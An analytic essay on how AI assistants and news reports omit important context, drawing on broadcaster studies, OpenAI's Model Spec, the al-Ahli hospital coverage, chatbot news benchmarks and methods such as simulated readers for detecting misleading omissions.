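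Giving each account space in strict proportion to its support doesn't suit short texts. An account with a tenth of the support would get 12 words in a 120-word summary, which is enough to mention it but hardly enough to explain it. The broadcasters' idea of *due impartiality* offers a solution. According to the EBU's toolkit, an answer can lack due impartiality if it leaves out an important viewpoint or doesn't put the relative strength of opposing views in context. So an assistant can give a weak account a full sentence if it uses another to tell readers how weak the account is.

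*Balance and fairness*, an ethics guide for journalists, describes a case that neither idea fully settles. A reporter quotes a government official who says she doesn't believe in global warming. The reporter must decide whether to add that there is a scientific consensus and, if so, whether to cite a source for it. The test of false beliefs suggests mentioning the consensus, since readers may otherwise think the question is open, and the correction needs only about ten words. But a story about a week of hot weather doesn't need to mention the "debate" at all.

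Some people will probably object whatever context an assistant includes or leaves out. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) sorts people's complaints about AI answers on political subjects, with separate categories for one-sided answers, missing real-world context, and false balance.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec is its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version includes a rule that models should assume an objective point of view. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this among the user-level rules, which users can generally override. Another of those rules lets a model present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. So a one-sided answer is adequate if the user knowingly asked for one, such as the strongest case for a new tariff.

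Other parts of the Model Spec affect context less directly. Under a clarity rule that *SpecEval* (2025) reprints, a model should be succinct and give a direct answer instead of a list of facts, then add its reasoning and relevant alternatives where appropriate. This is sensible for most questions, but the most direct answer to a question such as "Who blew up the bridge?" is often one side's accusation, and a model may treat the rival account as an "alternative" and drop it to save space. When nobody knows the answer, the model should say so directly.

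An example attached to a rule against targeted political manipulation shows how hard it can be to separate informing a reader from persuading one. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to tailor its political persuasion to the user but offers information relevant to the user's interests, including some that might matter to a parent of young daughters. Choosing facts by what a reader cares about is often good service, and which facts are material partly depends on that. But the choice can also persuade, because different facts about the same candidate would appeal to different parents.

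In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. They used 596 prompts covering 225 of its clauses and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per clause, so we can learn very little from these scores about missing context in news.

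Guo and Wolfe found that a grader with the complete Model Spec judged more accurately when each prompt came with a short rubric explaining what compliance meant in that case, even though in theory the Spec should be enough. If OpenAI's own grader benefits from such help, a model probably needs more than an instruction to be objective to work out which facts a summary of a port explosion must contain.

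### Choosing under a word limit

These standards can be combined into a procedure, which an assistant could follow when writing and a developer could follow when preparing a rubric:

1. Write the shortest direct answer to the question, and attribute any claim that comes from an interested party.
2. List the false beliefs that a reasonable reader could form from it, assuming that the reader will see nothing else.
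3. Correct the serious ones, either by adding a fact or by rewording or removing the statement responsible.
4. Add a rival account if evidence supports it, or if an identifiable party with some way of knowing puts it forward. Tell readers how strong the evidence is.
5. Read the result again, because each added fact can suggest something new.

Sometimes the corrections won't all fit. A rough way to rank them is by how many readers each one helps per word:

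benefit per word = (readers misled without the item − readers misled with it) × seriousness ÷ extra words

Suppose 80 of every 100 readers of ChatGPT's climate sentence infer the wrong share, and mentioning the 29 reduces this to 10. The correction adds five words, so it helps 70 ÷ 5 = 14 readers per word. Adding "The 29 were not a random sample" takes seven more words. If it helps half of the remaining 10 readers and the mistake is equally serious, it helps 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.7 readers per word, so mentioning the 29 should clearly take priority.

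These numbers are guesses, although researchers could replace them with measurements by testing readers. Seriousness is a value judgement, and people on different sides of a dispute will rate it differently. The formula also favours short corrections over long ones. If the worst false belief takes 30 words to correct, the writer should use them, or remove the statement that causes the belief, before adding several shorter, less important facts.

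### An invented example: the grain terminal

In this invented case, a grain terminal exploded six hours ago in the port of Sarn, which the country of Ardia controls and its neighbour Belmar claims. A user asks, "What happened at the Sarn grain terminal?" The assistant can use up to 120 words, and its search has found nine items that might belong in the answer.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
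| Ardia says that a Belmari missile hit the terminal | Include | It is a central claim about the cause, from a party that may know |
| Belmar denies this and says that ammunition Ardia had stored there blew up | Include | Without it, readers would take Ardia's accusation as the accepted explanation |
| A hospital that Ardia runs reports 14 dead and 40 injured | Include | Anyone asking what happened is likely to want to know whether people died |
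| Independent journalists and inspectors have not reached the terminal or the hospital, and neither government has published evidence | Include | This caveat limits all three claims above |
| Ardia's army took the port from Belmar two years ago | Include | It explains the dispute and why both governments have an interest in the story |
| Workers at the terminal went on strike last month | Leave out | Nothing connects the strike to the explosion |
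| Both governments have issued false denials about earlier attacks | Leave out | It adds little once readers know that nobody has confirmed either account |
| The terminal handles a third of the region's grain exports | Leave out | It answers a question about the consequences, which the user didn't ask |
| Grain dust can explode without any attack | Leave out, narrowly | Nobody has reported any sign of a dust explosion |

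The five chosen items fit into 105 words:

> An explosion wrecked part of a grain terminal in the port of Sarn about six hours ago. Nobody has independently established the cause. Ardia, whose army took the port from Belmar two years ago, says a Belmari missile hit the terminal. Belmar, which still claims the port, denies firing a missile and says ammunition Ardia had stored there blew up. Neither government has published evidence for its account. A hospital that Ardia runs in the port reports 14 people dead and 40 injured. Independent journalists and inspectors have not yet reached the terminal or the hospital.

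The caveat about the cause comes in the second sentence, before either explanation, because readers find it hard to give up an explanation they have already accepted. The two accounts get about the same space (19 and 22 words), which is fair only because neither government has published evidence. If inspectors found missile fragments, equal treatment would be false balance, and the summary should report the fragments before Belmar's denial. The summary uses "took" because Belmar's supporters would prefer "seized" and Ardia's "liberated", and either word would add a judgement the user didn't ask for.

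An assistant should include the hospital's figure even though an interested party supplied it. Readers can understand a doubtful number if they know who issued it, just as the judges in Basic's case thought investors could understand that a merger might not happen. Leaving the figure out might also suggest that nobody had died.

The strike did happen, and it was recent and local, so a model looking for background could easily include it. Readers would then assume it was relevant and might suspect the workers of sabotage. The EBU's toolkit describes a similar case, in which the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Copilot linked the public reaction to his later resignation as an adviser to Trump, implying that one had caused the other, for which there was no evidence. If the workers had struck over safety at the terminal, the strike would belong in the summary,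 along with the reason for it.

Leaving out the two governments' past false denials is harder to defend, because they bear directly on whether to believe either side. But describing an incident for each, and perhaps how it came to light, could take 40 words and would mostly repeat the warning that nobody has confirmed anything. Mentioning only one side's record would be shorter but would slant the summary. The false denials would belong in the summary if only Belmar had a record of them, or if Belmar had recently denied a missile attack on another port and later admitted it.

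If the user had asked whether bread would become more expensive, grain exports would be the most important context. The summary could then cover the port's history in a few words and might need only one sentence for all the rival accounts.

The hardest decision is whether to mention the dust. "Grain dust can also explode by accident" takes seven words, and the summary has 15 to spare. Readers who see only two accounts may assume that one of them must be right. But mentioning an accident when nobody has reported signs of one could suggest that investigators suspect it, and the second sentence already leaves the cause open. A careful editor could reasonably include the dust or leave it out. One credible report that the terminal's dust filters had failed that week would justify including it.

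## What changes when the facts are still coming in?

In the first hours after an event, a summary has to rely on claims and estimates, and some of them will turn out to be wrong. It can still be adequate if it shows who made each claim, when they made it, and what nobody has confirmed. When an event is new, AI assistants also often fail to find an article that contains the answer.

### Early figures

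The people who reach a disaster first, or who control access to it, often have a stake in how others see it. Officials estimate the death toll because nobody has had time to count the dead. Reporters publish what they have and replace it when they get better information.

The Myanmar earthquake of March 2025 shows how an estimate can stay in use after it stops being useful. Soon after a large earthquake, the US Geological Survey forecasts the number of deaths with a model that combines the strength of the shaking, the number of people living nearby and losses in past earthquakes. The model doesn't rely on a count of the dead, so the forecast is fast but very uncertain. As described earlier, several assistants repeated its range of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths but left out the 35% probability that the broadcaster RTVE said should accompany it.

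Even with the 35% included, the forecast is easy to misread. The other 65% is split between tolls below 10,000 and tolls above 100,000, and the sentence RTVE proposed doesn't show how. Readers would learn more from the probability that over 10,000 people had died.

The right wording also depends on the date. On the day of the earthquake, the forecast was probably the best guide to the scale of the disaster. By the time the broadcasters put their question to the assistants, about two months later, an answer should have begun with an actual count, its source and its date, and could have left out the forecast and its caveats.

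Assistants sometimes put old and new facts side by side without pointing out the conflict. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis, then gave the date of his death. In 2026, Full Fact also found chatbots presenting old figures as current. Assistants seldom leave a question open. They declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU study, counting those that broadcasters added themselves. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had given an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

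### One evening in Gaza

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion struck the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where many displaced people were sheltering. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) uses the newspaper's live blog and archived copies of its homepage to reconstruct what its readers saw that evening. All times are Gaza time, seven hours ahead of New York.

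| Time | What The New York Times published |
|---|---|
| 8:36 p.m. | Live blog: an Israeli strike has killed at least 200 people, according to Gaza's health ministry |
| 8:39 p.m. | Live blog: an Israeli military spokesman says "We're checking" |
| 9:09 p.m. | Homepage: "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say" |
| 9:25 p.m. | A second headline puts the dead at 500 or more |
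| 10:44 p.m. | The second headline adds that Israel is investigating and urges caution |
| 11:01 p.m. | Main headline: "At Least 500 Dead in Strike on Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say". The second headline gives Israel's claim that a Palestinian rocket misfired |
| 11:28 p.m. | Main headline: "Hundreds Dead in Blast at Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say". The second headline says that each side blames the other |

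All the main headlines named a source, but six days later the editors published a note admitting that the early coverage had "left readers with an incorrect impression about what was known". They wrote that the coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims and "did not make clear that those claims could not immediately be verified".

Attribution wasn't enough, partly because the first headline opened with the disputed cause, "Israeli Strike", and named the source only at the end. Yotam Ophir, a communications scholar, told The Forward that most people won't distinguish a statement attributed to Hamas from one attributed to a more reliable source, or to nobody. If he is right, a summary has to say outright that a claim is unconfirmed. The word "strike" also stayed in the headlines until 11:28 p.m. Pompilio and Wittes (2023) point out in *Governments and International Organizations Leave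 the Record Uncorrected* that "strike" implies an intentional attack, so even the headline above Israel's denial favoured one account.

The newspaper had Israel's first response three minutes after its first post, but the homepage didn't reflect it for another two hours. An assistant that retrieved only the homepage at 10 p.m. would have missed a caveat the newspaper had already published elsewhere.

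### What a summary could have said

At 9 p.m., 48 words would have been enough:

> An explosion hit al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City at about 7 p.m. Nobody has independently confirmed the cause or the number of dead. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, blames an Israeli airstrike and says at least 200 people died. Israel's military says it is checking.

The ministry gets more space than Israel here because it had offered an explanation and Israel had not. Making up a rival explanation for the sake of balance would have been speculation.

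By 11:30 p.m. there were two accounts, so the last sentence should change to "Israel's military blames a misfired rocket from Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group." Both accounts should then get roughly equal space, since neither had independent support. "Hundreds" would be a safer way to give the death toll than 500. The 500 figure was the newest, but it seems to have come from a mistranslated report that also counted the injured, so it was probably less accurate than the number it replaced.

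A writer that night might have wanted to include one of two pieces of background. The archbishop whose church runs the hospital said it had received at least three phone warnings to evacuate, which seems to point to Israel. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that every hospital in northern Gaza had received general orders to evacuate. Palestinian rockets often fall short, which seems to point to Islamic Jihad. The same report cites research, based on Israeli military data, that puts the failure rate at 10% to 20%. Either fact alone would have prompted readers to infer a culprit, as the hint about gambling debts did in the jewellery theft experiment. The writer should have included both facts in a longer summary and neither in a short one.

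By 19 October, a summary needed to include a third party:

> The cause of Tuesday's explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City is still unconfirmed. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blames an Israeli airstrike and reports 471 dead. Israel blames a misfired rocket from Islamic Jihad, which denies this. The United States, Israel's ally, says its early intelligence supports Israel's account and estimates that 100 to 300 people died.

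The American assessment adds weight to Israel's account because it drew partly on the US government's own satellite data. But readers couldn't inspect that evidence, and calling the US "Israel's ally" briefly explains why some people would doubt the assessment.

### Investigations that still disagree

Human Rights Watch published its findings on 26 November 2023, after studying videos, photographs and satellite images and interviewing five witnesses. In one video, recorded 160 metres away, its investigators heard a munition with a motor and saw a large fireball, consistent with burning rocket fuel. The crater was about 90 by 60 centimetres, too small for a large air-dropped bomb. The investigators concluded that such a bomb was "highly unlikely" and that the weapon was apparently a rocket of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use.

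The investigators did not conclude who had fired the weapon, and they called for further investigation. The US broadcaster VOA summarized their finding as evidence that a misfired rocket was the likely cause. That summary goes a step further than the investigators did, although the article also quoted their more careful wording.

The investigators could not corroborate the ministry's toll either. Its ratio of dead (471) to injured (342) was unusually high, and the director of the hospital that received the victims put the number of dead closer to 250.

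An Israeli military spokesman attributed most of the damage to a rocket's unburnt fuel, but Forensic Architecture, a university-based research agency, disputes the rocket account. According to its analysis, all 17 visible rockets in the salvo that Israel blamed had finished burning their fuel in flight, so none of them could have caused a fuel fire. Human Rights Watch, however, found that the rockets were visible only for the first seconds after launch and that nobody could establish their later paths precisely. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much the videos show, and the fuel argument wouldn't rule out a rocket that no camera recorded.

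Both organisations agree that Israeli officials and several news outlets misidentified widely shared footage of an object exploding in the night sky as the misfired rocket. The object was probably an Israeli interceptor missile, and it exploded too far away to have hit the hospital. An assistant that combined articles from October and November could easily support the rocket account with this footage, which the account's own supporters had stopped using as evidence.

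A summary written today should reflect the disagreement without splitting the space evenly:

> The cause of the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023 remains disputed. Most outside analyses, including those of US intelligence and Human Rights Watch, point to a rocket of a type Palestinian armed groups use. Forensic Architecture, a research agency, disagrees and argues that the weapon came from the direction of Israel. Estimates of the dead range from about 100 to the Gaza health ministry's 471. No independent investigator has reported examining fragments of the weapon.

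Fragments could probably show what kind of weapon it was. A witness told Human Rights Watch that staff from Gaza's interior ministry had collected all the shrapnel at the site. One Hamas official promised to show it to the world, but another said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Without the last sentence of the summary, readers might assume that experts had examined the weapon and disagreed.

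### How well chatbots answer questions about today's news

An assistant can follow all these rules and still fail if its search misses the relevant article. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how often that happens. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they took that day's articles from six BBC services (US and Canada, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and had a model write 25 questions per service. The resulting 2,100 multiple-choice questions had five options each, and six chatbots answered all of them with web search turned on.

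The researchers then tested four of the chatbots on 100 English questions with a subtle false premise. One question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation when the BBC had attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The correct answer to each of these questions was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions: correct | False premise: correct | False premise: noticed |
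|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | – | – |

Four chatbots scored above 90% on ordinary multiple-choice questions about events the BBC had reported only hours earlier. Each question came with five possible answers, which users don't normally supply. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

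The false premises lowered scores much more. GPT-5's score fell to 19%, close to the 17% expected from random guessing. Chatbots did far better in the NPR test of foreign propaganda, perhaps because fact-checkers had already written about those claims. The low scores may exaggerate the harm to users. Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but often chose a wrong option anyway. In an ordinary conversation, its warning about the premise would have been useful context even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

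Most errors on ordinary questions came from retrieval. In 39% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it relied on a related source with different details. It misread the right source in only 3%. When the researchers turned off web search for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other language services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English sources. They cited English Wikipedia more than any other site when answering Hindi questions. BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the share at 10% to 12%, so a chatbot that found only those sources chose the wrong answer. BBC Hindi's greater focus on local stories explains part of the gap, and sending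 all the searches from American servers may have widened it.

A model's training data doesn't cover this morning's events, so the model can give readers only the context about them that it retrieves. If its search returns only one side's statement, training it to write better caveats will do little. It could still learn to search again, since the model usually writes the queries and chooses among the results, or to tell the reader that it found only one side.

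However, retrieval may cause a smaller share of omissions than of factual errors. Each question in the study asked for one specific detail, which is easy to find in the right article. It is harder to decide that a reader needs a detail they didn't ask for, as ChatGPT's climate answer showed.

### Old news or a real dispute?

When a search does return several accounts, the assistant has to work out why they differ. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, collected 458 questions with about nine search results each. Trained annotators sorted the questions by the kind of difference between their results, and the researchers defined what a good answer should do in each case. The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, answered that way. "Two steps" means the model first identified the kind of difference and then wrote its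 answer.

| Difference between sources | Questions | What a good answer does | Ordinary prompt | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Answers directly, without hedging | 78% | 75% |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combines them without presenting a debate | 83% | 83% |
| Some sources are out of date or wrong | 67 | Uses the current, reliable answer | 74% | 76% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Describes the disagreement neutrally | 36% | 73% |

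With an ordinary prompt, the model handled real disagreements badly, usually by presenting one view or strongly favouring it. When asked to name the kind of difference between the sources first, it succeeded twice as often on disagreements but gave a few more poor answers when the sources agreed. Its success on disagreements rose further to 88% when the researchers told it the kind of difference, but even the best model they tested identified this correctly only 65% of the time.

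Models also made the opposite mistake, often hedging or listing several possibilities on questions with one correct, current answer. One answer presented an old and a newer total of visitors to the International Space Station as if two sources disagreed, when more people had visited in between.

The death tolls reported for al-Ahli differed in both ways. The ministry first reported 200 deaths and later 471, so a summary could drop the 200. But the American estimate of 100 to 300 was a rival to the 471, so a summary needed both. A model that always used the newest figure would have correctly replaced 200 with 471, but at 9:25 p.m. it would also have replaced 200 with the doubtful 500.

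The rule for disagreements could also produce false balance, because it requires a neutral description of every view even when the evidence is unequal. Cattan and colleagues didn't score whether answers gave each view its due weight. They took their questions from existing collections, which contain few events as new as the explosion was that evening. An assistant would need another category for such events, where the accounts conflict and nobody yet has the evidence to choose between them.

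Sometimes an apparent conflict disappears when the assistant reads more. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. An assistant that reads only snippets could report a dispute that doesn't exist.

### Writing about provisional facts

These cases suggest wording that separates what happened from what someone claims about it, at little cost in space.

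| Instead of | Write | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "An Israeli strike killed hundreds, officials say" | "An explosion killed many people. Gaza's health ministry blames Israel, but nobody has confirmed the cause" | Separates the event from the accusation |
| "The death toll is 471" | "By 19 October, Gaza's health ministry had reported 471 dead" | Gives the source and the date |
| "Between 10,000 and 100,000 people are estimated to have died" | "A US forecasting model gave a 35% chance that 10,000 to 100,000 people had died" | Shows that the figure is a forecast |
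| "The investigation continues" | "Fragments of the weapon could show what it was, but Gaza's authorities have not released any" | Tells readers what could settle the question |

The assistant should say when the source made the claim, which may be hours before the article appeared and days before the assistant answers. Someone who reads an undated "471 dead" a month later can't tell whether it is a final count.

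Saying what would settle a question is the easiest of these to leave out, but it helps readers judge how long to stay unsure. An official count may take a week, while a party that controls fragments may never release them. Naming the missing evidence also helps an assistant know what to search for when someone asks again.

Caveats go out of date as well. "Nobody has confirmed the cause" was correct at 9 p.m. on the day of the explosion. For many events, a caveat like that is wrong a week later, and a model that copies it from an old article will make a settled matter look open. An assistant should check the date of a caveat as carefully as the date of a number. It should also keep caveats specific, because readers can't tell from a general warning that "details may change" which details to doubt.

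### The correction that never arrives

A newspaper can update its story for anyone who opens the page again, but an assistant's answer stays unchanged in the chat, and someone who asked at 9 p.m. has little reason to ask again the next day.

Newspapers don't always make their corrections easy to find. Nieman Lab points out that the Times's note about al-Ahli didn't link to the coverage it criticised. According to The Dispatch's *A Dark Day for the Middle East—and Journalism*, the Times also changed "airstrike" to "explosion" in the title of a map without telling readers. An assistant that retrieves only one version of the map sees no sign that the title changed or that the cause was ever in doubt.

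Official statements can be worse. Pompilio and Wittes reviewed the reactions of governments and international organisations six days after the explosion and found that almost none had revised their first statements. The African Union had condemned "Israel's bombing", and the World Health Organization had condemned an "attack". The cause is still disputed, so not all of these statements are plainly wrong. But the Red Cross had cited reports that the hospital "was destroyed", which was false, and had not corrected that either. A model that treats such organisations as reliable may repeat what they said on the first evening as if it were their considered view.

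When a user returns to the same conversation, an assistant could search again before answering and begin with what has changed. For example, it could say, "Yesterday I gave a toll of 500. The ministry now reports 471, and US intelligence estimates 100 to 300." Developers could also offer to notify users when an important fact in an earlier answer changes, but they would have to decide which changes matter and store what each person had asked.

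Neither measure would reach people who ask once and leave, so the first answer they get has to stay accurate as the story develops. "At 9 p.m., Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike" will be true whatever investigators find, but "an Israeli strike killed hundreds" may not be. As in the grain terminal example, the caveat about the cause should still come before the accusation.

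## How can software find what a summary has left out?

Software can find an omission only by comparing a summary with something more complete. Researchers have tried using the full article, other reports of the same event, and the questions a newcomer would ask. Each comparison catches omissions that the others miss, but none is reliable enough to use alone.

### Two simulated readers

The most direct method is to have a language model play two readers, one who sees only the summary and one who sees the full source. If they understand the events differently, the summary probably left out something material.

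Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, built this method for news previews, meaning the headline and picture that people see on social media before they click. It has three steps:

1. A model reads the headline and picture as "an average news reader" and describes what seems to be happening.
2. The model does the same with the full article.
3. The model compares the two interpretations. The preview counts as misleading if the article significantly corrects, limits or overturns the first reader's idea of what happened, what caused it, who was responsible or how serious it was. If the article only adds detail, the preview passes.

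One preview showed soldiers under the headline "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". The first simulated reader thought the army was keeping order. According to the article, the soldiers were part of a failed coup in which more than 265 people died.

The same steps would work on an assistant's answer. One simulated reader would see only ChatGPT's sentence about extreme weather, and the other would see the article ChatGPT cited. They would disagree about how often climate change had made disasters worse.

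To build a benchmark, Li and colleagues took articles from an existing collection of illustrated news. They kept ten subjects, such as politics and conflict, and removed previews that only gave simple facts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro independently labelled each preview, and the researchers kept only those on which the two models agreed, about 84%. The final benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Three people checked the test set, and their judgements matched 94% of the labels.

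### Training a small model to notice omissions

Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that reads text and pictures, found 42% of the misleading previews before fine-tuning and 88% after. The table compares versions of this model trained in several ways with two other models that had no such training.

| Model | Misleading previews found | Fair previews wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
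| Qwen3-VL-8B, before fine-tuning | 42% | 5% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model | 76% | 4% | 86% |
| 8B, trained on the label only | 75% | 7% | 84% |
| 8B, trained on the label and its reason | 88% | 16% | 86% |
| 8B, also trained to write the interpretations, in one pass | 80% | 6% | 87% |
| 8B, also trained to write the interpretations, in stages | 57% | 2% | 78% |

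In the version that found 88%, the model reads the two interpretations, and training corrects only its label and the reason it gives. Li and colleagues justify this design by arguing that people can describe the same preview correctly in many different words, so training a model to reproduce one description mostly teaches it a style. They also wanted the model to learn which differences between two interpretations matter, which is a separate skill from writing the interpretations.

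Replacing the model's own interpretations with GPT-4.1's raised accuracy by 13 percentage points before fine-tuning but by only 4 afterwards. The fine-tuned model therefore depended less on having good interpretations. Learning the reason as well as the label also helped, probably because a label alone lets a model rely on superficial clues in the wording.

However, the advantage over training on the interpretations is smaller than the 88% suggests. The version that wrote everything in one pass was slightly more accurate overall. It missed more misleading previews but wrongly flagged far fewer fair ones, so the two versions may differ mainly in how readily they flag a preview.

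False alarms matter more in practice than on the benchmark, where half the previews were misleading. Suppose 14% of 1,000 AI answers lack important context, as in the broadcasters' study, and the rates in the table hold for them. The model trained on labels and reasons would flag 123 of the 140 bad answers and 138 of the 860 good ones, so more than half its warnings would be wrong. The version that wrote the interpretations in one pass would flag 112 bad answers and 52 good ones. Catching 11 more bad answers may be worth 86 extra false alarms if another check follows, but probably not if the software edits answers automatically.

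### From a warning to a correction

Li and colleagues also had models rewrite the misleading headlines, using at most three extra words. When the models received only the label "misleading", 17% of the rewrites succeeded. When Qwen3-VL-8B received the benchmark's explanation of what was wrong, it succeeded 88% of the time, even before fine-tuning.

A label marks a headline as incomplete but doesn't identify what is missing. An article may contain dozens of facts that the headline leaves out, most of which wouldn't help. Adding "during coup attempt" would fix the Turkish headline, but a model without an explanation might add the date instead.

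When Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the problem, explain it and fix it without help, it corrected 27% of the headlines. The version trained on labels and reasons corrected 75%, although its training included no rewriting. This suggests that an assistant's checking step should return a sentence such as "scientists studied only 29 of the 219 events", not just a low score.

These success rates probably overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use. Of the 500 misleading headlines in the test set, the researchers tested the models on 265 that GPT-5 had already fixed. They used the same procedure to label the headlines and to check whether the rewrites still misled. People accepted 95% of a sample of 100 corrections, but these came from the benchmark, not the trained model.

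Some previews were misleading mainly because of their picture, and new headlines fixed fewer than half of these. An assistant that answers only in text avoids this problem, but one that shows a photograph beside its answer would need to check the photograph and the text together.

### What the previews left out

Missing background or conditions caused 67% of the misleading previews in the test set, according to a model that sorted them into five categories. (An appendix gives 323 of 500, or 65%.) This category covers earlier events, later outcomes, key people and limits on a claim, so it includes many caveats as well as background. The other categories were misleading scale, missing viewpoints, misleading cause or timing, and everything else.

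Li and colleagues also measured whether the previews framed events differently from the articles. A model chose the three best-fitting frames for each text from a list of 15, such as "Economic", "Policy" and "Crime and Punishment". Misleading previews shared an average of about 1.7 of their three frames with their articles, an overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.2 for frames chosen at random. The researchers conclude that misleading omissions usually distort part of a story without changing its overall subject.

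That is plausible, but these frames are more like topics than frames in Entman's sense. The two summaries of the rail strike would probably get the same three labels, even though they blame opposite sides. An overlap of 0.56 therefore doesn't show that misleading previews leave readers' sympathies unchanged.

### Where simulated readers fail

A simulated reader is also a model, and its misreadings may differ from people's. The 94% agreement with people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the checkers saw the model's interpretations and verdict before giving their own. A stricter test would be to show the preview to people who hadn't read the article and ask them what had happened. The benchmark also excludes previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed, which were probably among the hardest.

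Real readers also differ in what they know. One checker didn't find the Turkish headline misleading because the picture made them think of the coup. A single "average" reader can't represent both that person and someone who has never heard of the coup. A developer could simulate several readers with different knowledge, but would still need to test some of them against real people.

Some of the previews that the benchmark labels misleading seem to be only incomplete. One headline reported that Bernie Sanders, then a presidential candidate, was campaigning in Columbia, South Carolina. The benchmark labels the preview misleading because the article was about anger at Wall Street in both parties. But Sanders did campaign there, and the headline doesn't lead readers to believe anything false about that.

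An assistant often takes a single fact from a long article, so this mistake would affect it more than it would affect a headline writer. A correct answer to "Where is Sanders campaigning?" could fail because the article is mostly about something else. To avoid this, a developer could ask both simulated readers the user's question and compare only their answers to it.

The method also assumes the article is true, which may be wrong when people dispute an event. Another headline reported the murder of David Kato, a Ugandan gay rights activist, after he won a court order against a newspaper that published the names of gay people. The benchmark counts the headline as misleading because it implies that he died for his activism, while the article reports that police blamed a personal dispute. The article also says that activists doubted the police account. If they were right, the headline gave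 readers a better idea of the motive than the police did.

Simulated readers can detect a conflict between a summary and its source, but they can't determine which is right. For example, a careful summary of the al-Ahli explosion would have conflicted with any article from that evening that presented an Israeli strike as established fact.

### Comparing reports of the same event

Other reports can supply facts that the source left out. An early study of this idea, *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024), used coverage from 41 news outlets of 82 controversial events, such as the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Its program splits all the articles about an event into sentences, uses a model to pick out the important ones, and lists those that each article lacks.

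A model needs context to judge how important a sentence is. Given only the sentence, it matched 62% of people's judgements, about what it would have scored by calling every sentence very important. With 100 words from a neutral article, it matched 85%, and the best model reached 90%. A combined summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as a neutral article, which is useful when people disagree about which source is neutral.

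How often a fact appears is a poor guide to its importance. A program that favoured sentences resembling the rest of the coverage did worse than the other models, because a crucial piece of evidence may appear in only one article. An assistant that keeps only what most of its search results mention would miss such evidence too.

Jaradat and colleagues then compared the number of missing statements with two sets of bias ratings for the outlets. More biased outlets tended to omit more, but the correlations were weak (0.28 and 0.32) and could be due to chance. The program sometimes counts a fact as missing when the article expresses it in different words. A three-sentence summary will leave out most of the important statements whatever its slant, so a developer can't use the raw count to judge short answers.

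### Omissions as links in a graph

A more recent method uses omissions to help identify fake posts on social media. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, describe a program called OmiGraph, which works as follows:

1. It finds the news items most similar to the post among those published in the previous three days.
2. It splits the post and the news items into sentences.
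3. A language model identifies facts that the post leaves out and suggests a motive for each omission, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions".
4. The program builds a graph, in which the sentences are points and the omissions and motives are links between them. A neural network adjusts its representation of each sentence according to the sentences linked to it, then predicts whether the post is fake.

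One false post claimed that Chicago had an official policy of "protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". A related article reported that the city planned to sue the Trump administration over a threat to its funding, and quoted the mayor's defence of the police. OmiGraph identified these details as context missing from the post.

When Wang and colleagues added OmiGraph to BERT, an older language model often used for such tasks, its accuracy at identifying fake posts rose from 71% to 75% in English and from 79% to 84% in Chinese. But those figures don't measure how well the program finds misleading omissions, because a true but misleading statement, such as ChatGPT's sentence about the weather, could count as real.

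Comparison with other articles may explain only part of the improvement. In one test on the English posts, the program had no other articles, and a language model guessed what each post might have omitted. Accuracy was still 73%, or 74% when the model had a list of eight common kinds of omission, so roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement remained. Such guesses may help to detect fake posts, but an assistant that added them to an answer could be giving readers false background.

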